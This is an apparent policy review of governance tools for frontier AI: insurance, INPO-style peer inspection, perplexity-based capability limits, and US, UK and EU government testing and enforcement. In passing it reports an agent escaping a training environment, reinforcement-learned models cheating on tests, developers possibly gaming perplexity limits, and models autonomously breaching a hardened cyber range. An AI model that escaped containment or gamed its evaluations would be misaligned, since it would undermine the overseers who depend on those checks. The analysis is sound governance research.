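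The pool employs nuclear engineers, who inspect each plant and can add a surcharge to its premium. A 1981 study calculated from the premiums that insurers expected a serious reactor accident about once in 400 years of operation, while the government's estimate was once in 20,000 years. A 1992 review of actual incidents found the insurers' figure closer to the truth. Insurers can therefore estimate a rare risk with little loss data if they study how accidents happen and have a lot to lose.

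However, the pool has succeeded partly because policy limits protect it from the largest losses. After inflation, it offers little more cover than it did in 1957. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews objections to treating AI like nuclear technology, including AI's many uses, its rapid development and how hard it is to detect.

### Mixed results in cyber insurance

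Cyber insurance is a closer match because the technology changes quickly, attackers adapt, and many clients depend on the same few suppliers. It is also the main evidence for sceptics. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) argues that cyber insurers largely failed to reduce their clients' risk.

Companies kept many cyberattacks secret, so insurers had little data and relied on long questionnaires. These might record that a client used encryption but not whether the encryption was set up properly. Most premiums depended on a client's revenue and industry, so a company that improved its security saved little. A stricter insurer risked losing clients to a competitor with an easier questionnaire.

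Some insurers also found that supplying clients with lawyers reduced claims more cheaply than improving security did. These lawyers sometimes discouraged investigators from recording which safeguards had failed, because the record could help someone sue. This may have reduced liability, but it prevented insurers and clients from learning how to prevent similar attacks.

Trout accepts that this happened but thinks insurers have improved. Many now scan clients' systems continuously, and they have largely agreed to require controls such as multi-factor authentication, which adds a second identity check at login. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits insurers with helping to make that control standard. Neither source compares insured companies with similar uninsured ones, so some of the improvement might have happened anyway.

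Trout also points out that cyber insurance is profitable. US cyber insurers' losses came to only 32.4% of their premiums in 2017, even though the NotPetya attack that year cost insurers about $3 billion. This is good evidence that insurers priced their total losses well, but weak evidence that their clients became safer, because an insurer can profit from badly protected clients if it charges them enough and excludes the worst disasters.

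The two sides disagree about whether AI will be easier to insure. Trout argues that insurers can test a model cheaply by attacking it, which nobody can do to a working reactor. Schwarcz and Wolff reply in effect that a test does not show how often harm occurs in practice. That is hard to learn because companies need not report many AI incidents and a victim may never learn that a hacker used AI. They want governments to require reporting first. The reports would also help insurers if regulators shared anonymised data with them.

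### Proposals for catastrophic losses

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes adapting the nuclear liability system to AI. After an event that caused or could easily have caused a catastrophe, the developer alone would be liable, whether or not it had been careless. The law would cap the developer's liability and require it to carry insurance.

Insurance has little effect if the client would not otherwise have to pay for the harm. Comments published in the Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) therefore argue that insurance probably will not work without liability. Geistfeld, in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, objects that strict liability would often compensate victims for injuries their health insurance already covers, and that customers would bear the extra cost through higher prices.

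In the 2025 paper, Trout sets out what a useful insurance requirement would look like:

- It would apply only to the few developers at the frontier.
- It would cover named catastrophic risks, including biological weapons and failures of critical infrastructure.
- Each developer would need at least about $2 billion of cover.
- The insurer would need a high financial rating and could not be a subsidiary that insures only its parent company.

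Trout thinks a broader requirement for about $100 million of cover would be less effective, because insurers would compete on price, learn about the risk from losses as they occurred and make little effort to prevent them. The largest developers would insure themselves through subsidiaries.

Insurers probably wouldn't sell the larger policies today. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects that a few might offer several hundred million dollars of cover at an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the insured amount, or $18 million to $30 million a year for a $300 million policy. The market would probably fail above about $500 million.

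Trout prefers a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. Each developer would help pay for the others' accidents, so it would have a reason to check their safeguards. US law also exempts insurers from much of federal antitrust law, though not from boycott claims, so developers might find it easier to pool loss data through a mutual than to exchange it directly. If developers would not form a mutual, the government could require insurers to create a joint pool like the nuclear one.

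A mutual would not solve the common-cause problem. Suppose six developers each have $2 billion of cover and a flaw in a shared training method causes a disaster at all of them. The mutual would owe $12 billion, and its owners would be the same six developers. Trout acknowledges that pooling works poorly for such risks and expects most of the benefit to come from monitoring and prevention.

The insurer would therefore need outside backing. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, suggest catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a specified disaster occurs. These bonds can pay the insurer quickly, but the payment depends on the specified event and may not match the actual losses. Governments can also provide backing. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost insurers $32.5 billion, many stopped covering terrorism, which held up major construction projects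 until the US government backed the coverage. But a government that backed AI developers without charging them for the risk would create moral hazard of its own.

Some losses are too large for any of these arrangements to cover. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. The damages would exceed any plausible policy's limit and bankrupt the developer, so it would have no financial reason to prevent even greater harm. The article proposes punitive damages, which exceed what is needed to compensate victims, as a further deterrent.

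Insurers also have to think of a disaster before they can price it. Trout found that life insurers, which had planned for pandemics, coped fairly well with COVID-19, while insurers covering business interruptions had not foreseen long lockdowns and lost heavily. Trout therefore suggests requiring AI insurers to search regularly for new threats and model possible disasters. To do this well, insurers would need developers' worst test results, but a developer that wants a lower premium has a reason to withhold them.

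## Common standards and inspection by peers

US nuclear power companies already show each other the kind of bad results that an AI developer might hide from its insurer. Every plant lets employees of other companies spend two weeks looking for its faults, and the resulting grade affects what the plant pays for insurance. Chemical companies also promised to hold each other to higher standards, but at first they had no outside inspectors or penalties, and their pollution fell no faster than that of companies that had not made the promise.

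### How nuclear operators inspect each other

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down because of human error, equipment failure and poor design. Industry leaders formed the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) within six months, according to *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)* (Wallace, 2011), a presentation by a former utility executive. After the accident, companies cancelled 100 planned plants. The government let many plants already under construction open, but it approved no newly proposed ones for more than three decades. Companies with well-run plants suffered along with careless companies. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) was the first in-depth account of the industry's response.

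INPO has about 300 employees and about 60 more on loan from the industry (Gallier 2026, *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*, an interview with an INPO executive). Power companies fund it, and their chief executives sit on its board.

Every two years, a team of INPO staff and experienced employees from other plants spends two weeks at each nuclear plant watching people work and reviewing data, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*. If operators have started silencing a troublesome alarm without checking what set it off, a visitor who runs a control room elsewhere may recognise the habit because she had to stop it at her own plant. The team describes the problem in its report, and the plant's managers reply in writing with what they will do about it.

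INPO then checks that they do it. Between visits, it monitors data that all stations report in the same form. If the alarm problem appears at several plants, INPO can warn the rest. In January 2026, nearly 70% of stations were in the category that needs the least attention from INPO, and it wants to raise that share to 90% by 2030.

INPO also grades each plant from 1, the best, to 5. The grades and reports are not public, but at a closed session of their annual conference, chief executives learn how the plants compare. A chief executive whose plant has a bad grade must then face peers whose businesses it endangers. If a problem persists, INPO can take it to the company's board. Wallace says that this pressure has led companies to replace executives and can lead to a plant's closure, and that the grade affects the price and extent of a plant's insurance.

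The pressure did not always work. Some members resisted INPO in its first five years, until a review by senior executives gave it more authority. At Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, INPO criticised the management for years with little effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then pressed its criticism of the owner's management, and the company's top executives left the following year.

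The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) inspects nuclear plants more closely than the regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), does. The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, called INPO's process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does" (Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*). INPO cannot revoke a licence, but a company that ignores it knows that the NRC can revoke one.

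### Did peer inspection make reactors safer?

Wallace compares a typical plant in the 1980s with one in about 2011:

| | 1980s | About 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity produced, as a share of the maximum possible | 63% | 91% |
| Automatic emergency shutdowns per year | 7 | 0 |
| Radiation exposure | Within legal limits | One-sixth of the 1980s level |

He credits INPO and self-regulation. But every US operator joined INPO, so nobody can compare members with similar companies that stayed out. The government also tightened its rules and enforced them more strictly after the accident, as The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* points out. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) finds signs that plants became safer because the industry lost the favourable treatment regulators and politicians had given it since the 1950s.

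Financial incentives also contributed. From the late 1990s, many states opened their electricity markets to competition, and almost half of the country's reactors went to companies that earned more when their plants ran more. *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (Davis and Wolfram, 2012) links these changes to a 10% improvement in operating performance. They came too late to explain the earlier gains, but they account for some of the rise to 91%.

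A plant can also run more of the time without being safer. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost through the steel lid of the reactor. Routine inspections by INPO and the NRC had missed the corrosion for years while the plant kept producing electricity. The fall in emergency shutdowns is better evidence that INPO improved safety, because shutdowns often result from the poor maintenance and operating mistakes that its teams look for. INPO probably made plants safer, but nobody has measured by how much.

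### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In December 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The plant belonged to a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide. In 1988 the main US trade association for chemical makers adopted a programme called Responsible Care, which required every member to accept a set of principles and follow codes on matters such as preventing pollution and operating plants safely. Members assessed their own progress and reported it to the association.

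King and Lenox (2000) tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*. US law requires many factories to report how much of each toxic chemical they release, so King and Lenox had figures for members and non-members from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, estimated how much pollution to expect from a plant of a given size in each branch of the industry, and treated plants that released more than expected as poor performers.

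Members improved no faster than non-members, and some estimates suggest they improved more slowly. Companies that polluted heavily for their size were also more likely to join. They could benefit from the programme's reputation without doing much to meet its standards, because the association had not expelled anyone for breaking the codes.

Pollution was falling across the whole industry in these years, so a before-and-after comparison of members alone, like Wallace's for nuclear plants, would have made Responsible Care look like a success.

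Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) reached a harsher verdict in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* Using data from 1988 to 2001 and accounting for companies' choice of whether to join, they found that members' plants released about 16% more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants outside the programme. Yet in a companion study they estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants. One plausible reason for the difference is that an explosion damages the company's own plant, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours. The codes may have helped companies do what was already in their financial interest, which would still be useful but would not solve the problem of harm to others.

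From 2005 the association required members to have outsiders certify their management systems. Both 2013 studies use data from before the change, so they cannot show whether it worked. Certification stops members from assessing themselves, but a certifier can confirm that a company has a procedure for reducing pollution without measuring its emissions. The company also still hires the certifier.

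### Why the two programmes differed

After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, a co-chair of the presidential commission that investigated it urged oil companies to follow the example of the nuclear and chemical industries (NEI Nuclear Notes, 2011). The commission argued that an industry's reputation depends on its "lowest-performing members", according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety*. Nuclear power's reputation depends on its worst performers much more than the chemical industry's does.

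Suppose, for example, that an accident at any nuclear plant would cost every power company $2 billion, and that peer inspections cut the yearly chance of one from 2% to 1%. Each company then saves an average of $20 million a year, so it should be willing to pay for inspections of other companies' plants. If a chemical accident would cost each of the other companies only $20 million, inspections that reduce the risk by the same amount save each of them $200,000 a year, and few will pay much or risk a quarrel with a fellow member.

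| | INPO | Responsible Care before 2005 | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who takes part** | Every US nuclear utility | Well over 100 companies, with many others outside | Six signatories of the White House accord |
| **Cost to others of one company's accident** | Very high | Usually low | Low so far; high after a disaster |
| **Who inspects** | INPO staff and peers | Nobody from outside | An auditor that each company chooses |
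| **Penalty for poor performance** | Pressure from peers, costlier insurance | Little or none | None in the accord |
| **Regulator in reserve** | Can close a plant | Enforces pollution law, but not the codes | No US licence to withdraw |
| **Competition between members** | Limited | Strong | Very strong |

Frontier AI, like nuclear power, has few companies; a description of INPO on the NRC's website lists only 27 members. It is less clear whether AI companies share a reputation. The Medicare breach was OpenAI's alone, but the law Australia now plans would also cover other developers. However, a customer who loses trust in ChatGPT can quickly switch to Claude. Competitors may therefore gain from a small scandal and lose only from a large one, so they have little reason to help each other prevent small ones.

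### What AI companies have agreed on so far

The companies that signed the September accord promised to meet regularly about safety standards. Mascellino reports that the accord also leaves open the possibility that governments will eventually turn its measures into law.

Standards need common methods. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes ways to test for dangerous abilities, including threat simulation. To find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, testers ask beginners to carry out a harmless imitation of the main steps, some with the model's help and some without. If 30% succeed with the model and 10% without it, the model has raised the success rate by 20 percentage points.

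A common method lets an outsider compare two companies' results. Without one, if one company tests beginners and another tests trained biologists, equally dangerous models may score 20 points at the first and 5 at the second. But the Forum does not visit its members to check that they run the test properly, and neither it nor the accord sets a penalty for companies that don't. So far these efforts resemble Responsible Care in its early years more than INPO, although the auditors due by the end of December could begin to change that.

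### A shared limit on capability

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a much more demanding standard, a common limit on how capable models may become. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested gauging capability by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text that was not in its training data.

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Before each token, it assigns a probability to every possible next one. If it gave the *n* tokens that actually came next the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

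log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

and perplexity is *e* raised to that power. Suppose the passage has three tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The product is 1/64, and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, or 4. On average the model was as unsure as if it had been choosing between four equally likely tokens. A better model has a lower perplexity. Researchers also call log-perplexity "loss".

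Pachocki expects powerful new abilities to appear when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.7, but does not know which abilities they will be. He wants developers to agree not to pass a set level until they can understand and monitor models better, for example by finding a successor to reading a model's written reasoning, as they do now (Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

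Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, backed limits on how much smarter than people AI can get in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November. They proposed that the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and that a developer should have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

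Perplexity is a useful measure because it has kept tracking progress while many benchmarks have become too easy. Developers can also use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. A company could therefore see a limit approaching before it had a finished model to sell.

Comparing companies is harder because their models split text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a 600-character passage equally well, each with a total loss of 130. If the first splits the passage into 130 tokens and the second into 200, their log-perplexities are 1.0 and 0.65. Under a limit of 0.7, only the second company would have to stop. Dividing the loss by the number of characters instead gives both models about 0.22,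 so companies can be compared this way if they all use the same text and no model has trained on it.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, raised a deeper objection on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that a limit on loss would miss much of what makes models capable, would be easy to game and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. Pretraining loss does not reflect this second stage of training, in which a model learns by trying tasks and receiving rewards for success.

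OpenAI's older models GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of general capability, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning (Lorica 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). A limit on pretraining loss would have treated them the same. It could also make matters worse by pushing developers toward reinforcement learning, which brings its own alignment problems. For instance, a model rewarded for passing a test may learn to cheat on it.

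Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, note that a developer could game a perplexity limit by building an extremely capable model that never uses the letter "Z". The model would predict ordinary text badly and so appear weaker than it was. They still think the limit would do some good as one measure among several, partly because a number is harder to fudge than a written argument that a model is safe.

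Pachocki had himself acknowledged that perplexity leaves out advances made after pretraining, is hard to compare between companies and does not correspond to particular dangers. Nobody knows how low it can go. He and Kaplan therefore disagree less about the measure's flaws than about how much to rely on it. It would work better as a warning than as a limit. A low reading could trigger extra tests of the finished model, including tests of what reinforcement learning had added, and the results could determine whether the company may continue. Someone would still have to check that each company reported its figures honestly.

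### An INPO for AI

INPO-style inspectors could do that checking. In the closest detailed proposal, Brundage and colleagues call for a non-profit body to oversee AI auditors. The government would have the final say on its standards, and it could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Unlike INPO, which inspects the plants themselves, this body would inspect the auditors.

A closer copy would have a permanent staff, paid for by all the frontier developers, and engineers on loan from each. A team might spend two weeks at one company, check whether its test environments are sealed, recalculate its perplexity figures and ask employees what they do when a deadline is close. It would then grade the company and show the grade to the chief executives of all the developers. Engineers who had dealt with an escaped model at their own company would know where to look, while few government inspectors or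 accountants would.

Secrecy is a more serious obstacle to peer inspection in AI than it was for INPO. Power companies mostly served separate areas and had little to lose by showing each other how they ran a reactor. When a similar body was proposed for oil drilling, Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* warned that companies would worry about exposing proprietary information and breaking antitrust law. AI companies have even more to hide. The evaluators for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had deep access, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they found most informative before publication to avoid helping other developers, so it would be very unlikely to show that evidence to an engineer on loan from OpenAI.

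The body could reserve training methods and unreleased results for its permanent staff, and let visiting engineers examine only security, test procedures and incident handling. The exchange over perplexity also suggests that companies will reveal more when others do the same. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Pachocki knew his figures would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. Anthropic published its own figures within weeks. Including Chinese developers will be harder. Hatz describes a study of nuclear safety cooperation between the United States, Russia and China, which found that sharing complex safety technology requires great trust because each side may expose sensitive information.

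Large companies could also write rules that keep small ones out. If a standard required monitoring that cost $5 million a year, OpenAI would barely notice, but a start-up might have to close. INPO now faces a version of this problem. Only one of nine new nuclear companies had joined it by April 2026, according to Futurism, citing Camacho's reporting. Futurism blames the profit motive, while INPO's Jeff Place says the companies understandably want to protect their designs. INPO's voluntary system once covered the whole industry, but it may soon no longer do so.

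An AI body could tie its strictest rules to a model's capabilities, so that companies with less capable models would not pay for safeguards they did not need. It could also give outsiders a majority of the votes, to stop the biggest AI developers from setting terms that suit only themselves. Similarly, when INPO's accrediting board reviews a training programme, three of the five people who decide do not work for a nuclear utility.

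Competition makes it harder for AI companies to judge each other fairly. Constantin reports that OpenAI paused work on its strongest models in September because an agent had escaped from a training environment. The company says the pause came "at a real competitive cost". Rivals can catch up or win customers during such a pause, whereas utilities gain little when a nuclear plant elsewhere shuts down. The rivals' engineers would thus have a reason to grade OpenAI too harshly. They might also grade each other leniently, expecting the same in return. The permanent staff should therefore decide the grades, as INPO's do.

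A common limit would make stopping less of a disadvantage, because everyone would have to stop at the same point. It would also give companies more reason to cheat, since one that secretly continued would pull ahead of all the others. INPO, the nuclear industry's own inspection body, could identify the problems at the Peach Bottom plant, but the plant shut only when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered it to. If six AI chief executives learned that a seventh company had passed the limit, they could complain to its board, but they might face an antitrust suit if they agreed to cut it off. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has therefore proposed principles for legislation, which include audits, evaluators inside companies and a speed limit to stop AI from improving itself without human control (Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

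## Government testing and supervision of developers

Governments can do something a developer's peers cannot, which is to order it to stop. Most of the public bodies that deal with frontier AI lack that power, however, because they play only some of four possible roles:

- **Testing:** finding out what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold.
- **Convening:** bringing companies and officials together to exchange warnings and agree on methods.
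- **Setting rules:** deciding what developers must do and how much risk is acceptable.
- **Enforcing:** investigating developers that may have broken the rules and penalising those that have.

Suppose a developer suspects that its next model can break into hospital networks. It might lend the model, with its safeguards switched off, to an agency that only runs tests, because the agency's experts may find something the developer's staff missed. If the agency can also fine the developer, the developer's lawyers will want to review everything first. NASA, not the FAA, collects pilots' reports of their own mistakes because pilots are likewise more guarded with an agency that can penalize them.

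An agency that both promotes and regulates an industry may be too lenient. The US Atomic Energy Commission did both for nuclear power until 1975, when the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over regulation. But separating testing from regulation can also cause problems, because the testers may find a danger and be unable to stop the release, and the regulator has to rely on what the company tells it.

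| | Roles | What goes in | What comes out | Can it delay a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **US:** Commerce Department's testing centre and its partner agencies | Testing, convening | Models, by agreement | Assessments for developers and officials; few public reports since June 2026 | Not under the voluntary framework, but OpenAI has delayed one at the government's request |
| **UK:** AI Security Institute | Testing, some convening | Models, by agreement | Advice to developers and ministers; public reports | Only if the developer chooses to wait |
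| **EU:** AI Office | Testing, convening, enforcing; it also oversaw the drafting of the code of practice | Safety frameworks, model reports and answers to formal questions; access to models on demand | Required changes, binding commitments, fines | It does not approve releases, but the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |

### The US testing centre

The US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), as "super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.

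NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes a centre that makes voluntary agreements with developers, leads unclassified tests for risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, and checks foreign models for hidden backdoors. The centre also represents US interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. This task fits badly with testing, since the centre may hesitate to publish a result that a foreign regulator could use against an American company.

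Anthropic and OpenAI have let the centre test their models before release since 2024, and many other leading developers agreed to do so in May 2026, according to the James Madison Institute, which opposes AI licensing.

The centre also chairs a taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS). According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, its founding members in November 2024 included the Defense Department, the National Institutes of Health, and the Energy Department with ten of its national laboratories. More than ten agencies were taking part by May 2026. They develop tests together and carry out joint risk assessments and red teaming. If a model explains how to build part of a nuclear weapon, a weapons scientist at a national laboratory can judge whether the explanation would work. The Commerce Department has few people who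 could make that judgement, and a private evaluator might not be allowed to know whether the explanation is correct.

The US centre is small for this job. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News in November, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its UK counterpart's. By Brundage and colleagues' estimate, that budget would pay for at most ten moderately thorough audits. One director lost the post within days of being hired in April, and his replacement left in July. The head of NIST now also serves as acting director.

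The public, including hospitals and insurers that could use the test results, also sees less of the centre's work. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that administration officials told the centre in June to pause public reports on its model reviews. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let the centre resume publishing (Office of Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026)).

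Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported that in October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. The move could bring the centre more influence and money, but critics told the Associated Press that political staff might soften its findings to please the industry.

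### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking skills. In section 3 of the order, which the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) reproduces, he gave officials 60 days to create a classified test of hacking ability and a voluntary procedure for developers whose models do well on it. The procedure has four steps:

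1. A developer asks the government whether a model still in development counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. Officials measure the model's hacking ability with the classified benchmark. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, decides whether the model is covered. The director first consults the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, other defence officials.
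3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. Early access should help operators of essential services to find and repair weaknesses before attackers get a similar tool.

The 30 days end when trusted partners get the model, even if the public gets it later. If a developer plans to give a model to selected banks on 1 October and to everyone on 1 November, the government could start testing on 1 September.

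Classifying the benchmark prevents developers from training their models on its questions and keeps attackers from learning which skills worry the NSA most. But a developer that disagrees with the result may be unable to check it. Officials share assessments only "as appropriate", and the order gives nobody a right to enforce it in court. The benchmark measures only hacking, so a model that is very good at helping someone grow a virus could still fall below the threshold.

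Section 3 ends with a clause barring its use as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The clause does not limit officials' powers under other laws, and ten days later the administration used one of those powers.

### The framework and the releases it affected

On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and the public lost access to them. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the decision was arbitrary. It apparently followed a report from Amazon of a jailbreak, and it was not based on formal tests or an agreed threshold. The restriction was temporary, and Anthropic was selling newer Fable models by November.

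OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-5.6 openly two weeks later, but at the government's request it began with a small group of trusted partners, whose names it shared with officials. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Axios reported on 8 July, 12 days after the limited launch, that the administration had approved a broad one.

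Officials finished the framework itself in early August. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft (Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026)), and the companies invited to a White House meeting agreed to it (Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026)). The White House did not publish it, and had still not done so by 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed what outsiders did not know. What they do know comes mostly from people who attended the briefings and spoke to reporters. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes these terms:

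- The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither phrase clearly.
- During the 30-day review, the model stays in a high-security environment with restricted access and detailed logs of who uses it.
- Officials from several parts of the administration take part in the review.
- It excludes open models, which anyone can download.

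Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. Testing a model at that stage shows more accurately what customers will get and avoids changes to the model partway through, but it leaves the developer less time to fix what the testers find.

Excluding open models is harder to justify on safety grounds, because testing before release matters most for models that cannot be withdrawn afterward. CAISI can download and test open models without permission, as it did with GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, but only after their release, when attackers can download them too.

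Neither the White House nor any developer appears to have said which models have gone through the finished framework. GPT-5.6 is the best-documented case of the government influencing a release date, and it came before the framework was complete.

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the result a licensing system that is "voluntary" in name only. Conner wrote that article too, so the two pieces don't support the claim independently. OpenAI did agree to wait, but it did so two weeks after the government had taken a competitor's model off the market, so it is impossible to tell how much it acted out of cooperation and how much out of fear. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Conner's better objection is that the system lacks safeguards, because a company that the government treats unfairly has no published standard to point to.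 A licensing law would at least specify what a developer must show, who decides and how to appeal.

### What the UK institute found

The UK AI Security Institute, part of the government's science and technology department, has tested frontier models since 2023. It has no power to demand access to a model or to block a release. Developers give it access voluntarily, in some cases before release or with safeguards switched off. Testing without safeguards lets the institute measure what a model could do for someone who had bypassed them.

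Some of its tests use cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model can attack without harming anyone. On 1 December 2026 the institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. The range imitates a company's well-protected network, and the testers had not planted a way to break in. Both OpenAI models took it over without human help in every run they completed, and did original security research in the process. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. No model had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended network until April.

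The range had no staff trying to stop the attack, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the testers intended. The results are therefore strong evidence that the models can move through a hardened network on their own, but weaker evidence that they could defeat a company whose security team was watching.

OpenAI had rated both models "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its framework, which calls for safeguards during development as well as at release. The institute concluded that its results support the rating, providing an outside check on a judgment that most companies base on their own tests. Insurers and auditors can also use the finding because the institute published it.

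This is the easiest kind of feedback, because the institute agreed with OpenAI and GPT-6.2 Astra was already on sale. It would be a harder test if a developer judged a model safe enough to release and the institute disagreed. The institute could warn the developer, tell ministers and publish its findings, but the developer could still release the model.

### The EU code's safety chapter

The EU starts from legal duties. Under the AI Act, providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, must assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. They must notify the AI Office, a part of the European Commission, without delay when a model falls into this class, as EUbusiness notes. The safety and security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, from July 2025, gives them a way to show that they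 are meeting these duties. A developer that signs it commits to a full risk management cycle:

1. **Framework:** the developer writes down how it will assess risks and what level it will accept. It sends the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming it, and reviews it at least once a year.
2. **Identification:** it always considers four risks, namely chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. It also looks for others.
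3. **Analysis:** it builds risk scenarios, tests the model and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. Independent outside evaluators normally test the model too.
4. **Decision:** it compares the results with criteria it set in advance, allowing a safety margin, and goes ahead only if the risks are acceptable.
5. **Model report:** it tells the AI Office what it tested, which safeguards it uses and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable.
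6. **Monitoring:** it watches the model in use and reports serious incidents. It updates the model report when its reasons for accepting the risk no longer hold, and generally at least every six months for its most capable models.

The AI Office does not have to approve a model report, so the developer can usually submit it on the day of release. Only the developer's own decision in step 4 can then keep a dangerous model off the market. The code's main contribution is a dated record of the developer's reasons. With GPT-6.1 Astra, outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI had set its standard before or after seeing the test results, but a regulator with the framework on file could.

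Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI are among the code's signatories, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign but still has to obey the Act. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, points out that companies that haven't signed the code can expect more questions and have to answer them in more detail.

Christoph describes three powers that the Commission can use one after another. It can demand documents and information (Article 91). If these are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts, with access that may include source code (Article 92). It can then require the developer to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Article 93). Before that last step, the Commission and the developer may hold a "structured dialogue", and the Commission can make legally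 binding any promises the developer offers.

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide yearly turnover (about 11 days' sales) or €15 million, whichever is higher. Suppose a new model would raise a large developer's sales by 20%. Delaying it by a month would cost about 1.67% of a year's sales (20%/12). A developer that cared only about money would then release on time unless it thought the chance of the maximum fine was above 56% (1.67/3). The power to withdraw the model is a stronger deterrent, because the developer would lose all the sales it had hoped to gain in Europe.

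### EU enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August. The AI Office supports them with a panel of 60 independent scientists, a secure channel for whistleblowers, and another for companies that build products on a developer's model (European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026)). A hospital software supplier, for example, could use the second channel to complain that a developer had not given it the information it needed.

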